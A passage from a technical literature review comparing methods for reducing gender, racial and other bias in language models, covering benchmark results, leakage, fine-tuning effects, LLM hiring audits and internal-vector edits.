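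The table counts how often each technique moved the stereotype scores of BERT and GPT-2 closer to 50% across both benchmarks. It also gives perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, for the models debiased for gender. BERT's perplexity is approximate and cannot be compared with GPT-2's.

| Technique | Gender scores improved | Race and religion scores improved | Perplexity, BERT | Perplexity, GPT-2 |
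|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 4.47 | 30.2 |
| Self-Debias | 4 of 4 | 8 of 8 | 5.49 | 31.9 |
| SentenceDebias | 4 of 4 | 4 of 8 | 4.48 | 65.5 |
| Counterfactual augmentation | 2 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 4.10 | 35.3 |
| INLP | 4 of 4 | 2 of 8 | 6.15 | 42.5 |
| Dropout | 1 of 4 | 5 of 8 | 4.20 | 37.4 |

Meade and colleagues rank Self-Debias first because it was the most consistent. It also improved all but one of the stereotype scores for ALBERT and RoBERTa. But INLP achieved the best result on three of the four gender bias scores in the table, and SentenceDebias did on the fourth.

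They also conclude that the techniques work less consistently against racial and religious bias than against gender bias. This is true of INLP and SentenceDebias on BERT and GPT-2, and INLP even raised BERT's race score on CrowS-Pairs from 62.3% to 68.0%. Counterfactual augmentation and dropout show the opposite pattern, both in the table and on SEAT, where they increased both models' gender associations and reduced their racial and religious ones.

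Some of these changes rest on very few examples. CrowS-Pairs has only 105 pairs about religion, so Self-Debias's improvement of GPT-2's score from 62.9% to 58.1% amounts to five pairs. SentenceDebias overcorrected on the same pairs, lowering the score to 35.2%.

Most of the techniques made the models worse at predicting text. SentenceDebias more than doubled GPT-2's perplexity. Self-Debias raised perplexity by 6% for GPT-2 and 23% for BERT. Meade and colleagues call its effect on language modelling minimal, which describes the GPT-2 result better than the BERT result.

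This damage makes the stereotype scores hard to interpret, because a model that chooses at random scores 50%. If a model with a score of 60% started choosing at random on a fifth of the examples, its expected score would fall to 58% even though it hadn't unlearned any stereotypes. INLP lowered BERT's gender score on CrowS-Pairs to a nearly ideal 51.1%, but it also raised perplexity by 38%, so some of the improvement may come from damage to the model.

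The team also fine-tuned the gender-debiased models on GLUE, a set of standard language-understanding tasks. For BERT and GPT-2, average performance stayed within 1.5 points of the original models' average. Meade and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning lets a model relearn what it needs for the task. If so, the model might also relearn a bias, but they did not test whether the fine-tuned models treated groups equally.

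### Why a stereotype score does not measure leakage

SEAT, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs measure what a model associates with words for different groups. They involve no task label, no attacker, and no author whose gender or dialect a model might reveal. A model could therefore score exactly 50% on StereoSet and still encode a writer's dialect clearly enough for an attacker to recover it.

Self-Debias, the survey's top-ranked technique, changes only how the model chooses words and leaves its parameters and representations alone. It therefore can't reduce leakage from representations, and an attacker who receives the vector for a text could infer the protected attribute exactly as well as before. For the same reason, Meade and colleagues could not test it on SEAT or GLUE, and a developer who uses BERT as the encoder for a classifier can't use it to debias that classifier.

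INLP changes representations, but Meade and colleagues trained it to detect words such as *he* and *she* in Wikipedia sentences. On Bios, researchers train it to detect the gender of the person a biography describes. Its result in one setting is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform in the other.

The benchmarks also give conflicting results. Before any debiasing, GPT-2 has much less gender bias than BERT on SEAT, with an average effect size of 0.11 against 0.62, but slightly more on StereoSet, with a score of 62.7% against 60.3%. GPT-2 showed no statistically significant bias on any of SEAT's six gender tests, which Meade and colleagues regard as a reason to doubt SEAT. They add that these benchmarks can show that a model is biased but not that it is unbiased. The stereotypes in StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs came from North American crowdworkers, so the scores may not reflect biases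 elsewhere.

### What the literature reviews conclude

Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2023) give recommendations but do not rank techniques in *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, the best-known review of language models. They count BERT as a large language model, so they cover many of the methods that researchers have tested on Moji and Bios. They sort techniques by whether they change the model's input, its training, its behaviour during prediction or its finished output, and report that very few studies compare techniques across these stages.

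They suspect that training methods aimed at a model's vectors will have limited effect, because bias in the vectors is only weakly related to bias in later tasks. They also suggest that methods aimed at the attention layers, which determine how much each word influences the others, may work better because much of the bias may reside there. Both are hypotheses for future research.

The review includes only papers that propose a new technique, metric or dataset. Its evidence on techniques therefore comes largely from their inventors, who have a reason to present them favourably. Gallegos and colleagues warn that papers often declare a model debiased if any one metric improves. *A Survey on Fairness in Large Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) groups debiasing methods for medium-sized models by whether they address bias in the model itself or bias in its performance on tasks.

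Two other reviews cover classifiers for tabular data, such as census or credit records. *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu, 2023) examined 33 methods from 25 frequently cited papers and concluded that the results "cannot be directly compared" because the papers used different fairness metrics, models and datasets. For example, two methods for the same type of classifier have known accuracies on the same census data, but their fairness results can't be compared because one paper used the ratio of favourable decisions between groups and the other used its own score.

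Waller and colleagues found no consensus on whether to debias the data, the training or the finished predictions. They recommend changing the training when the developer has access to the model, because changing the data is intrusive and changing the predictions can improve a fairness metric without making decisions fairer. For example, a developer could equalise the share of favourable decisions across groups by reversing some decisions at random.

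*Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reviews 341 publications and does not rank the methods either. It excludes methods tested only on text or images. Only nine of the publications measured how well an attacker could predict the protected attribute from a representation, so the review contains almost no evidence about leakage. It is most useful here for its detailed account of how researchers test their methods.

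*Stereotype Detection in Natural Language Processing* (Cignarella, Giachanou and Lefever, 2025) covers ways to find stereotypes in text and does not compare debiasing techniques, but it draws on a distinction from social psychology that helps to explain the disagreements. A *stereotype* is a belief about a group, *prejudice* is a negative feeling towards it, and *discrimination* is an action that disadvantages it. StereoSet tests for something like stereotypes and a TPR gap is closer to discrimination, but researchers call both bias.

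### Does bias in the vectors predict bias in the task?

Many researchers measure bias upstream, in word vectors or a pretrained model, and hope that reducing it will also reduce bias downstream, in the tasks people use the model for. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested this assumption on hundreds of trained models. They measured upstream bias with WEAT, the single-word test on which SEAT is based. They counted 34 papers from 2020 alone that relied on WEAT or SEAT.

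The researchers trained word vectors, measured their bias with WEAT and fed them into downstream models for coreference resolution in English and hate-speech detection in English and Spanish. They measured downstream bias as the differences between groups in precision and in recall (the true positive rate). They then made the vectors more or less biased and repeated the measurements to get enough results to calculate the correlation between WEAT scores and the downstream measures.

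They made these changes by removing stereotypical or anti-stereotypical sentences from the training text and by moving trained word vectors closer together or further apart. They avoided methods that only remove a gender direction, because these leave words with similar stereotypes clustered together and so might change the WEAT score without changing downstream behavior.

The correlation was moderately high in a few conditions but absent or negative in most. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues therefore advise researchers to measure bias directly in the application. They used word vectors that, unlike BERT's, are the same in every sentence, but they argue that a more complex model is unlikely to make the two kinds of measure agree.

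Part of the mismatch arose because the tests used different words. WEAT compares words for men and women with words for careers, science, family and art, whereas the coreference test uses particular occupations. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with WEAT word lists taken from the downstream tests. It then found a moderate to high correlation for coreference, but still little or none for hate speech.

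The upstream score can't substitute for the downstream one, even when the two are highly correlated. In the 2024 analysis, vectors with a WEAT score of zero still led to a difference of about 0.1 in the F1 scores for coreference. A developer who checked only the vectors would have concluded there was no bias.

The choice of dataset matters in the same way. Orgad and colleagues found a strong relation between an upstream measure and several downstream ones when they took both kinds of measurement on the same dataset. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) revisited the same task and found that an upstream measurement from a different dataset explained only 2.5% of the variation downstream.

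*Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) compared several upstream measures with the gaps of five language models fine-tuned on Bios. One variant of WEAT correlated strongly with the gaps, and CrowS-Pairs correlated less strongly. With only five models, a correlation must exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant, so the ranking of the measures is uncertain.

Upstream measures can therefore predict task bias when they cover the same words, people and texts as the task, but even then they do not predict it for hate speech. According to the literature review in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026), researchers increasingly treat bias as a set of measurements that depend on context rather than as a single quantity.

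### Does upstream debiasing survive fine-tuning?

Even if an upstream score doesn't predict task bias, debiasing a model before fine-tuning might still help. This is appealing because one organisation could debias a model once for everyone who later fine-tunes it.

*On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) presents evidence that the effects of debiasing can carry over to new tasks. Jin and colleagues first fine-tuned a language model on one or more tasks with a debiasing objective. They then replaced its classification layer and fine-tuned the whole model on a new task without further debiasing. They tested this approach on hate speech detection, toxicity detection, occupation prediction from short biographies and coreference resolution, and concluded that it was effective.

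Steed and colleagues reached a more sceptical conclusion in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (2022). Elsafoury and colleagues' experiments on toxic comments also count against upstream debiasing, because applying SentDebias before fine-tuning mostly did not make the models fairer.

These results may conflict less than they seem to. SentDebias removes directions associated with words for a group, whereas Jin and colleagues trained the model to do a task without relying on the group, which is much closer to what the later task requires. The effect of such training could survive fine-tuning even if the effect of erasing word associations does not. But no experiment described here applied both methods to the same model and tasks, so this explanation is untested.

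### Few datasets and weak comparisons

A ranking based on one or two datasets may not hold on others. Hort and colleagues reviewed 324 publications that included experiments, among others that did not. Those 324 publications used an average of 2.7 datasets each, and 77% of the publications used Adult, a dataset of 1994 census data. The task on Adult is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, and later research showed that a model's measured fairness depends on the threshold chosen.

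Experiments on text confirm that the dataset can change the ranking. INLP, for example, ranked last on Moji but first on Facebook posts.

The measures vary even more than the data. Hort and colleagues counted 109 fairness metrics, and 45% of the publications used only one. Relying on one metric matters because improving it can worsen another. Waller and colleagues describe a method that reduced the gap in true positive rates but increased the equalised-odds gap.

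Many papers do not test their method against a competitor at all. Hort and colleagues give the share that made no comparison with another debiasing method:

| What the method changes | Publications with experiments | No comparison with another debiasing method |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 114 | 44% |
| Training process | 184 | 36% |
| Finished model or its predictions | 52 | 31% |

Most papers compared their method with a model that had no debiasing. This can show that a method works, but not that it works better than another. Only 143 of the 324 publications stated how many times the researchers repeated the experiment with different splits of the data, so readers often can't tell whether a small advantage was luck.

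These counts do not measure how carefully researchers tuned the rival methods they included. Reruns such as Shen and colleagues', in which several older methods improved, give better evidence on tuning. *Fair Enough*, by Han and colleagues, showed that the rule for choosing a model's settings can also determine which method ranks first.

Han and colleagues add that this problem affects methods aimed at bias in the vectors, since the strength of these methods depends on settings such as the number of directions to remove. Meade and colleagues' main results give one score per technique for each model and benchmark, so they compare the techniques only at the settings used. A milder SentenceDebias might have done less damage to GPT-2, and a stronger Self-Debias might have reduced stereotypes further.

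### Which disagreements are real

Two studies contradict each other only if they measured the same thing under the same conditions and got different results. By this standard, many of the apparent disagreements about debiasing are not contradictions:

| Apparent disagreement | Likely reason | Contradiction? |
|---|---|---|
| INLP gave BERT the best gender score on SEAT, but nonlinear attackers can still recover gender after INLP | One result concerns word associations and the other leakage | No |
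| Debiasing raises accuracy on Moji in some experiments and lowers it in others | Some test sets are balanced and others are skewed | No |
| WEAT predicts bias in coreference in one analysis but not reliably in another | Only one analysis matched WEAT's word lists to the task | No |
| Debiasing before fine-tuning helps in some experiments but not in others | The studies debiased their models in different ways | Unclear |
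| As stereotyping in the training tweets increases, adversarially trained models become less fair in one study but not in another | The studies probably chose their models by different rules | Partly |
| INLP leaves a TPR gap of 0.095 on Bios with BERT in one paper and 0.065 in another | The implementations or training runs differed | Yes |

The INLP figures truly conflict, because both papers applied the same method to the same benchmark with the same type of encoder. The dispute about fine-tuning matters more in practice. To settle it, researchers would have to debias one pretrained model in several ways, fine-tune each version on the same tasks, and measure the gaps between groups in each version's predictions.

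## Tests on large language models and on data without attribute labels

Most debiasing experiments used small or frozen encoders and datasets that record each person's gender, race or dialect. Organisations are now more likely to prompt or fine-tune a large language model, and they may lack attribute labels because of privacy law or incomplete records.

Text embeddings can reveal an attribute even when an organisation has no record of it. Agarwalla and Sayer (2026), in *Hidden Signals in Language*, used embedding models to turn Reddit comments into vectors, then trained simple classifiers on the vectors to predict attributes such as the commenter's gender and country. The classifiers often beat a naive guess, though their success depended on the topic and the attribute.

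### Prompting a model not to discriminate

The easiest way to debias a large language model is to tell it to ignore protected attributes. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether such instructions work in hiring. They gave models real information technology résumés, changed the names to suggest a Black or White, male or female candidate, and asked whether to offer an interview.

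They measured the difference in interview rates between groups, which is a gap in decisions, not a measure of leakage. It isn't a TPR gap either, because the data don't record which candidates deserved an interview.

Karvonen and Marks found racial gaps of about two percentage points or less in four open-weight models when they used a simple prompt with an instruction against bias. They then added a company's name and location, and a description of its culture from its careers page. The gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points, even though the instruction against bias stayed the same. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points when the prompt included details about Meta.

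Asking these three models to reason before answering removed the gap, but a gap returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. For that test, the team used Claude 3.5 Sonnet because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone. The models' written reasoning did not reveal the problem. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name changed, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

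All the gaps favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men, but other studies suggest that this direction is not universal. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, audited 14 models with 24,024 paired postings each and found that the direction of bias had reversed across model generations. Only one model favoured White-coded names, and it also favoured male-coded ones.

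According to the literature review in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), many current models score women higher, but ChatGPT reproduced the gendered framing of job descriptions in male-dominated fields. Tan and colleagues, using Singapore résumés, found an advantage for cues associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. A fixed correction in favour of one group could therefore make some models more biased.

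### Editing internal directions

Karvonen and Marks compared prompting with an edit to the models' internal vectors. They computed one direction for race and one for gender from artificial decision scenarios, so the method needs no attribute labels for real applicants. For each attribute, the edit is

$$h \leftarrow h - (u \cdot h - b)\,u, \qquad u \propto \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sigma}, \qquad b = \frac{u \cdot \mu_1 + u \cdot \mu_0}{2}$$

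Here $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the two groups' mean vectors, σ contains the standard deviation of each coordinate, and *u* has length 1. The edit gives every vector the same component along *u*, halfway between the two groups. The team applied it to every word-piece in every layer.

This edit resembles mean projection, except that mean projection sets the component to zero, which left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers in early trials. The edit moves both groups to the midpoint, so it doesn't depend on which group a model favours.

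Dividing by σ helped preserve the Gemma-3 models' general ability, but the edit then no longer guarantees equal group means. Suppose the means differ by (2, 1) and the standard deviations are 2 and 0.5. Then *u* points along (1, 2), and after the edit the means still differ by (1.2, −0.6). A linear attacker could use that difference. Karvonen and Marks aimed to remove the attribute's influence on decisions, and their hiring results don't show how much leakage remained.

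The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test and usually to below 1. It also worked when the only hint of race was a college affiliation, such as Howard University or Georgetown University, although the team had computed the directions from other cues. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, and 1.1 and 3.7 for two Gemma-3 models.

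These results suggest that the directions affected hiring decisions, unlike those in Bourrel and colleagues' speech experiments, which had little effect on recognition errors. However, Karvonen and Marks cite Nguyen and Tan (2025), whose edits removed about half of the racial bias in two smaller models and generalised poorly to differently worded prompts. Editing also requires access to a model's internals, which customers of most commercial models don't have.

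### Seven methods on income records

Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Mediator*, compared seven debiasing methods on one decision task. They gave LLaMA-2-Chat 13B records from the Adult census dataset and asked it to predict income. Their own method, FairMed, adjusts internal vectors to weaken associations between groups and stereotyped concepts. DAMA edits the model's weights. The study measured performance gaps:

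| Method | TPR gap, gender | TPR gap, race | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.23 | 64.4% |
| Anti-bias prompt | 0.11 | 0.06 | 57.1% |
| Self-Debias | 0.09 | 0.12 | 49.7% |
| SentenceDebias | 0.11 | 0.08 | 68.4% |
| INLP | 0.06 | 0.06 | 71.4% |
| DAMA | 0.05 | 0.08 | 70.6% |
| Counterfactual augmentation | 0.07 | 0.03 | 51.4% |
| FairMed | 0.04 | 0.01 | 69.5% |

Every method narrowed both gaps. The four that edit vectors or weights directly also raised accuracy, while prompting, Self-Debias and counterfactual augmentation lowered it. INLP, one of the oldest methods, was the most accurate, and its gaps were close to the smallest. Self-Debias was the least accurate, although it ranked first in Meade and colleagues' survey of stereotype benchmarks.

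The accuracy figures are low, however. About three-quarters of the people in Adult earn $50,000 or less. If the test records kept that mix, a model that always predicted a low income would have been more accurate than every method and had no gap. If the test records were balanced, Self-Debias and counterfactual augmentation did about as well as guessing, which would partly explain their smaller gaps. The comparison comes from the paper that introduced FairMed, so it is weaker evidence for FairMed's lead than for the general pattern.

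### Side effects on other biases

Reducing one bias can affect others. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, tested this on ten models with one to seven billion parameters. They targeted stereotypes about gender, race, religion or profession, one at a time, and measured all four after each attempt. They used four techniques:

- Logit steering removes a bias direction from the vectors in the second-to-last layer.
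- Activation patching removes it from the last five layers.
- BiasEdit changes weights in one layer so that stereotyped and anti-stereotyped endings become equally likely.
- Prompt debiasing adds an instruction to avoid a given bias, with examples of neutral statements.

The study measured stereotyped answers on StereoSet. Its main score multiplies coherence, the percentage of examples in which the model prefers a meaningful ending to an unrelated one, by a factor that is 1 when the stereotype score is at the ideal 50%:

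$$\text{ICAT} = \text{coherence} \times \frac{\min(S,\; 100 - S)}{50}$$

where *S* is the stereotype score. With a coherence of 90 and a stereotype score of 60, the result is 90 × 40/50 = 72. If debiasing lowers the stereotype score to 55 but coherence to 78, the result is 70.2. The combined score has fallen even though the model prefers fewer stereotypes.

Of the 160 attempts, 20.6% significantly improved the combined score for the targeted bias. The score became significantly worse in 31.5% of the 480 measurements of untargeted biases. Attempts to reduce racial bias lowered the score for race by 1.70 points on average and the score for profession by 3.20.

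BiasEdit lowered the targeted stereotype score in 72.5% of attempts, compared with 45.0% for prompting, 42.5% for activation patching and 35.0% for logit steering. But Chand and colleagues trained BiasEdit on StereoSet examples, which gave it an advantage on that benchmark. In one attempt, BiasEdit greatly reduced stereotyping on an untargeted dimension but lowered coherence by more than 20%.

Chand and colleagues attribute the side effects to overlap between the directions that represent different biases. General damage to the models could also be a cause, since seven of the ten became less coherent on average and the smaller ones generally lost more coherence. The results for religion are also noisy, because the benchmark had only 78 examples and each one changes the stereotype score by about 1.3 points.

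Meade and colleagues' warning that debiasing can damage language ability therefore still applies to newer models. These experiments don't show whether erasing one attribute widens the TPR gap for another.

### Whether the gain comes from debiasing or from fine-tuning

A model fine-tuned on debiased text differs from the original model in both the amount of training and the data it was trained on. Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, separated these effects by also fine-tuning each model on similar text that had not been debiased.

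To debias the text, they used a language model to help list words for each group, such as *woman* and *man*. They then deleted strongly stereotyped sentences and added copies of others with the words swapped. Since the text mentioned men more often, the swaps added mentions of women. One version swapped words automatically, while the other also checked grammar and context.

The team tested three models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters for gender bias. RedditBias, CrowS-Pairs and BBQ test for stereotyped associations or answers, and HONEST looks for hurtful completions. The team's own test asks the model to complete sentences such as "The nurse is a" and measures how far the answers lean towards one gender. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

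| Measure (ideal value) | Original model | Fine-tuned on unchanged text | Simple swaps | Checked swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedditBias (0) | −4.75 | −1.16 | −1.41 | −1.55 |
| CrowS-Pairs (50%) | 64.1% | 60.3% | 63.1% | 62.5% |
| BBQ (0) | 0.112 | 0.016 | 0.056 | 0.077 |
| HONEST (0) | 0.147 | 0.124 | 0.117 | 0.121 |
| Imbalance, stereotypically male jobs (0) | 0.290, men | 0.304, men | 0.138, women | 0.026, men |
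| Imbalance, stereotypically female jobs (0) | 0.211, women | 0.100, women | 0.349, women | 0.245, women |

Both debiased versions did better than the original model on all four standard benchmarks, but a model fine-tuned on unchanged text did better than either on three of the four. Much of the apparent gain therefore came from fine-tuning itself.

The new test did show an effect of debiasing. Checked swaps almost removed the imbalance for stereotypically male jobs, but for stereotypically female jobs they left a larger imbalance towards women than unchanged text did. Adding mentions of women increased female completions for both kinds of job, which reduced the imbalance for the male jobs and worsened it for the female ones. Averaging over all jobs could have hidden this difference.

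Every fine-tuned version of this model also lost 5 to 6 points of accuracy on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test. The same doubt about fine-tuning applies to Meade and colleagues' results for dropout and counterfactual augmentation, since both techniques train a model further.

Swapping words is also harder in ordinary text than in benchmark sentences. A human reviewer checked 100 sentences for each attribute and judged only 40% of the simple version's decisions correct for gender, 23% for age and 6% for religion. The checked version raised these figures to 77%, 78% and 46%, but it made so few swaps for age and religion that it reduced the imbalance between groups by only 6% and 7%. The good results from swapping in several studies of toxic comments may not carry over to ordinary text.

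### Using profile texts instead of attribute labels

H-SAL, the method of Shao and colleagues, reduces performance gaps without attribute labels by using what people write about themselves. It extends SAL, a linear erasure method that removes the directions in which representations vary most closely with an attribute. H-SAL replaces the attribute label with a vector *p* computed from the person's profile:

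$$\Omega = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i h_i\, p_i^{\top}, \qquad h \leftarrow h - U_k U_k^{\top} h$$

The matrix Ω measures how the two sets of vectors vary together. Singular value decomposition of Ω finds the directions in *h* most strongly connected to the profiles, and $U_k$ contains the first *k* of them. If people whose profiles mention Indian cities also tend to phrase their answers in a certain way, H-SAL can remove that pattern even though nobody has recorded their country.

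The profile has to reveal the attribute, and it has to do so through the same patterns that connect it to the text. Shao and colleagues show what this implies for single numbers with non-negative correlations. If the text has a correlation of *a* with the profile, and the profile has a correlation of *b* with the attribute, the correlation between text and attribute is at least

$$ab - \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

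With *a* = *b* = 0.9 this bound is 0.62, but with *a* = *b* = 0.7 it is slightly below zero and guarantees nothing. The case for using profiles at moderate correlations therefore depends on experiments.

The team tested H-SAL on answers from four Stack Exchange communities: Stack Overflow, Mathematics, SuperUser and English. The task was to predict whether an answer's score reached a threshold of two or three, treating that as a sign that readers found it helpful. The team compared groups by country, gender (inferred from first names), type of display name, reputation and level of engagement. The last two measure status on the site and are not protected characteristics.

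BERT, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stayed frozen, and a simple classifier made the predictions. The table gives TPR gaps in percentage points, averaged over the three models and four communities. SAL used the attribute labels and removed as many directions as there were groups.

| Attribute | No erasure | 50 random directions | SAL | H-SAL, 5 directions | H-SAL, 50 directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
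| Display name | 5.9 | 5.3 | 4.6 | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| Gender | 6.2 | 6.5 | 6.3 | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| Country | 9.6 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 5.7 | 4.8 |
| Reputation | 9.8 | 9.2 | 2.7 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Engagement | 8.6 | 7.4 | 2.3 | 4.1 | 3.1 |

Removing random directions changed the gaps by about a point at most. With five directions removed, H-SAL did about as well as SAL on country and better on display name, but worse on reputation and engagement. Removing 50 directions with H-SAL narrowed the gaps further but lowered accuracy by about two points, compared with about one point or less for SAL.

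The results for gender are inconclusive. The SuperUser test set had only 376 answers with a gender label. After H-SAL, the gap on this set was 10.4 points, with a 95% interval from 4.2 to 21.5.

Linear erasure worked on the larger models much as it did on BERT. On Stack Overflow, H-SAL reduced the reputation gap from 6.3 points to 0.1 with BERT, from 9.9 to 0.3 with Llama and from 9.7 to 0.5 with Mistral. But with Llama, H-SAL widened the country gap in the English community from 6.5 to 10.9 points, although one of the five countries had only 118 answers in that test set.

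Shao and colleagues measured performance gaps but did not run attackers on the edited vectors, so their results do not show how well H-SAL hides an attribute. They also used attribute labels to measure the gaps. A developer without labels can run H-SAL and choose *k* based on how much accuracy they are willing to lose, but needs labels for at least a test sample to check whether the gaps have closed.

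### Removing words about protected attributes

Another approach is to label words instead of people. Greco, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *NLPGuard*, developed a system that finds the words a classifier relies on, identifies those about protected attributes and changes the training data to make them less influential. It works in three steps:

1. An explanation method, integrated gradients, estimates how much each word contributes to each prediction. The system averages these scores to rank the words.
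2. GPT-3.5 decides which of the top words refer to any of nine protected characteristics, such as race, disability or religion.
3. The system edits the training texts that contain those words, and the developer retrains the classifier on the result.

The main test used a BERT model that detects toxic comments. It had rated a friendly remark about a city with many Black residents as probably toxic. Of the 400 words that most strongly predicted toxicity in the model, GPT-3.5 linked 93 to protected attributes. A dictionary from earlier research contained only nine of the 400 words, so a fixed list like that would have missed most of the 93.

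Greco and colleagues compared five ways of changing the data.

| Change to the training data | Words about protected attributes in the top 400 | F1 score for detecting toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 0.815 |
| Delete sentences containing the words | 37 | 0.816 |
| Delete only the words | 40 | 0.828 |
| Replace each word with a similar one | 56 | 0.812 |
| Add copies with five similar words | 80 | 0.783 |
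| Replace each word with a more general one | 51 | 0.812 |

Deleting worked better than replacing, perhaps because the replacements were often about protected attributes too. The retrained models also began to rely on new words about protected attributes. After sentence deletion, 21 of the 37 such words they relied on were not among the original 93. De-Arteaga and colleagues saw a similar shift when they removed pronouns from Bios.

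NLPGuard is mainly evaluated by counting the protected-attribute words among a model's most predictive words. This count does not measure leakage, performance gaps or the rate of stereotyped answers. GPT-3.5 both chose the words to remove and judged the retrained models, so a protected-attribute word it failed to recognise would be neither removed nor counted. Its agreement with two experts was only moderate to substantial.

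The method suits toxicity detection, where mentioning a group should not by itself make a comment toxic. It is less suited to a task like Moji's, where dialect shows in spelling and grammar throughout a tweet and few words refer to race.
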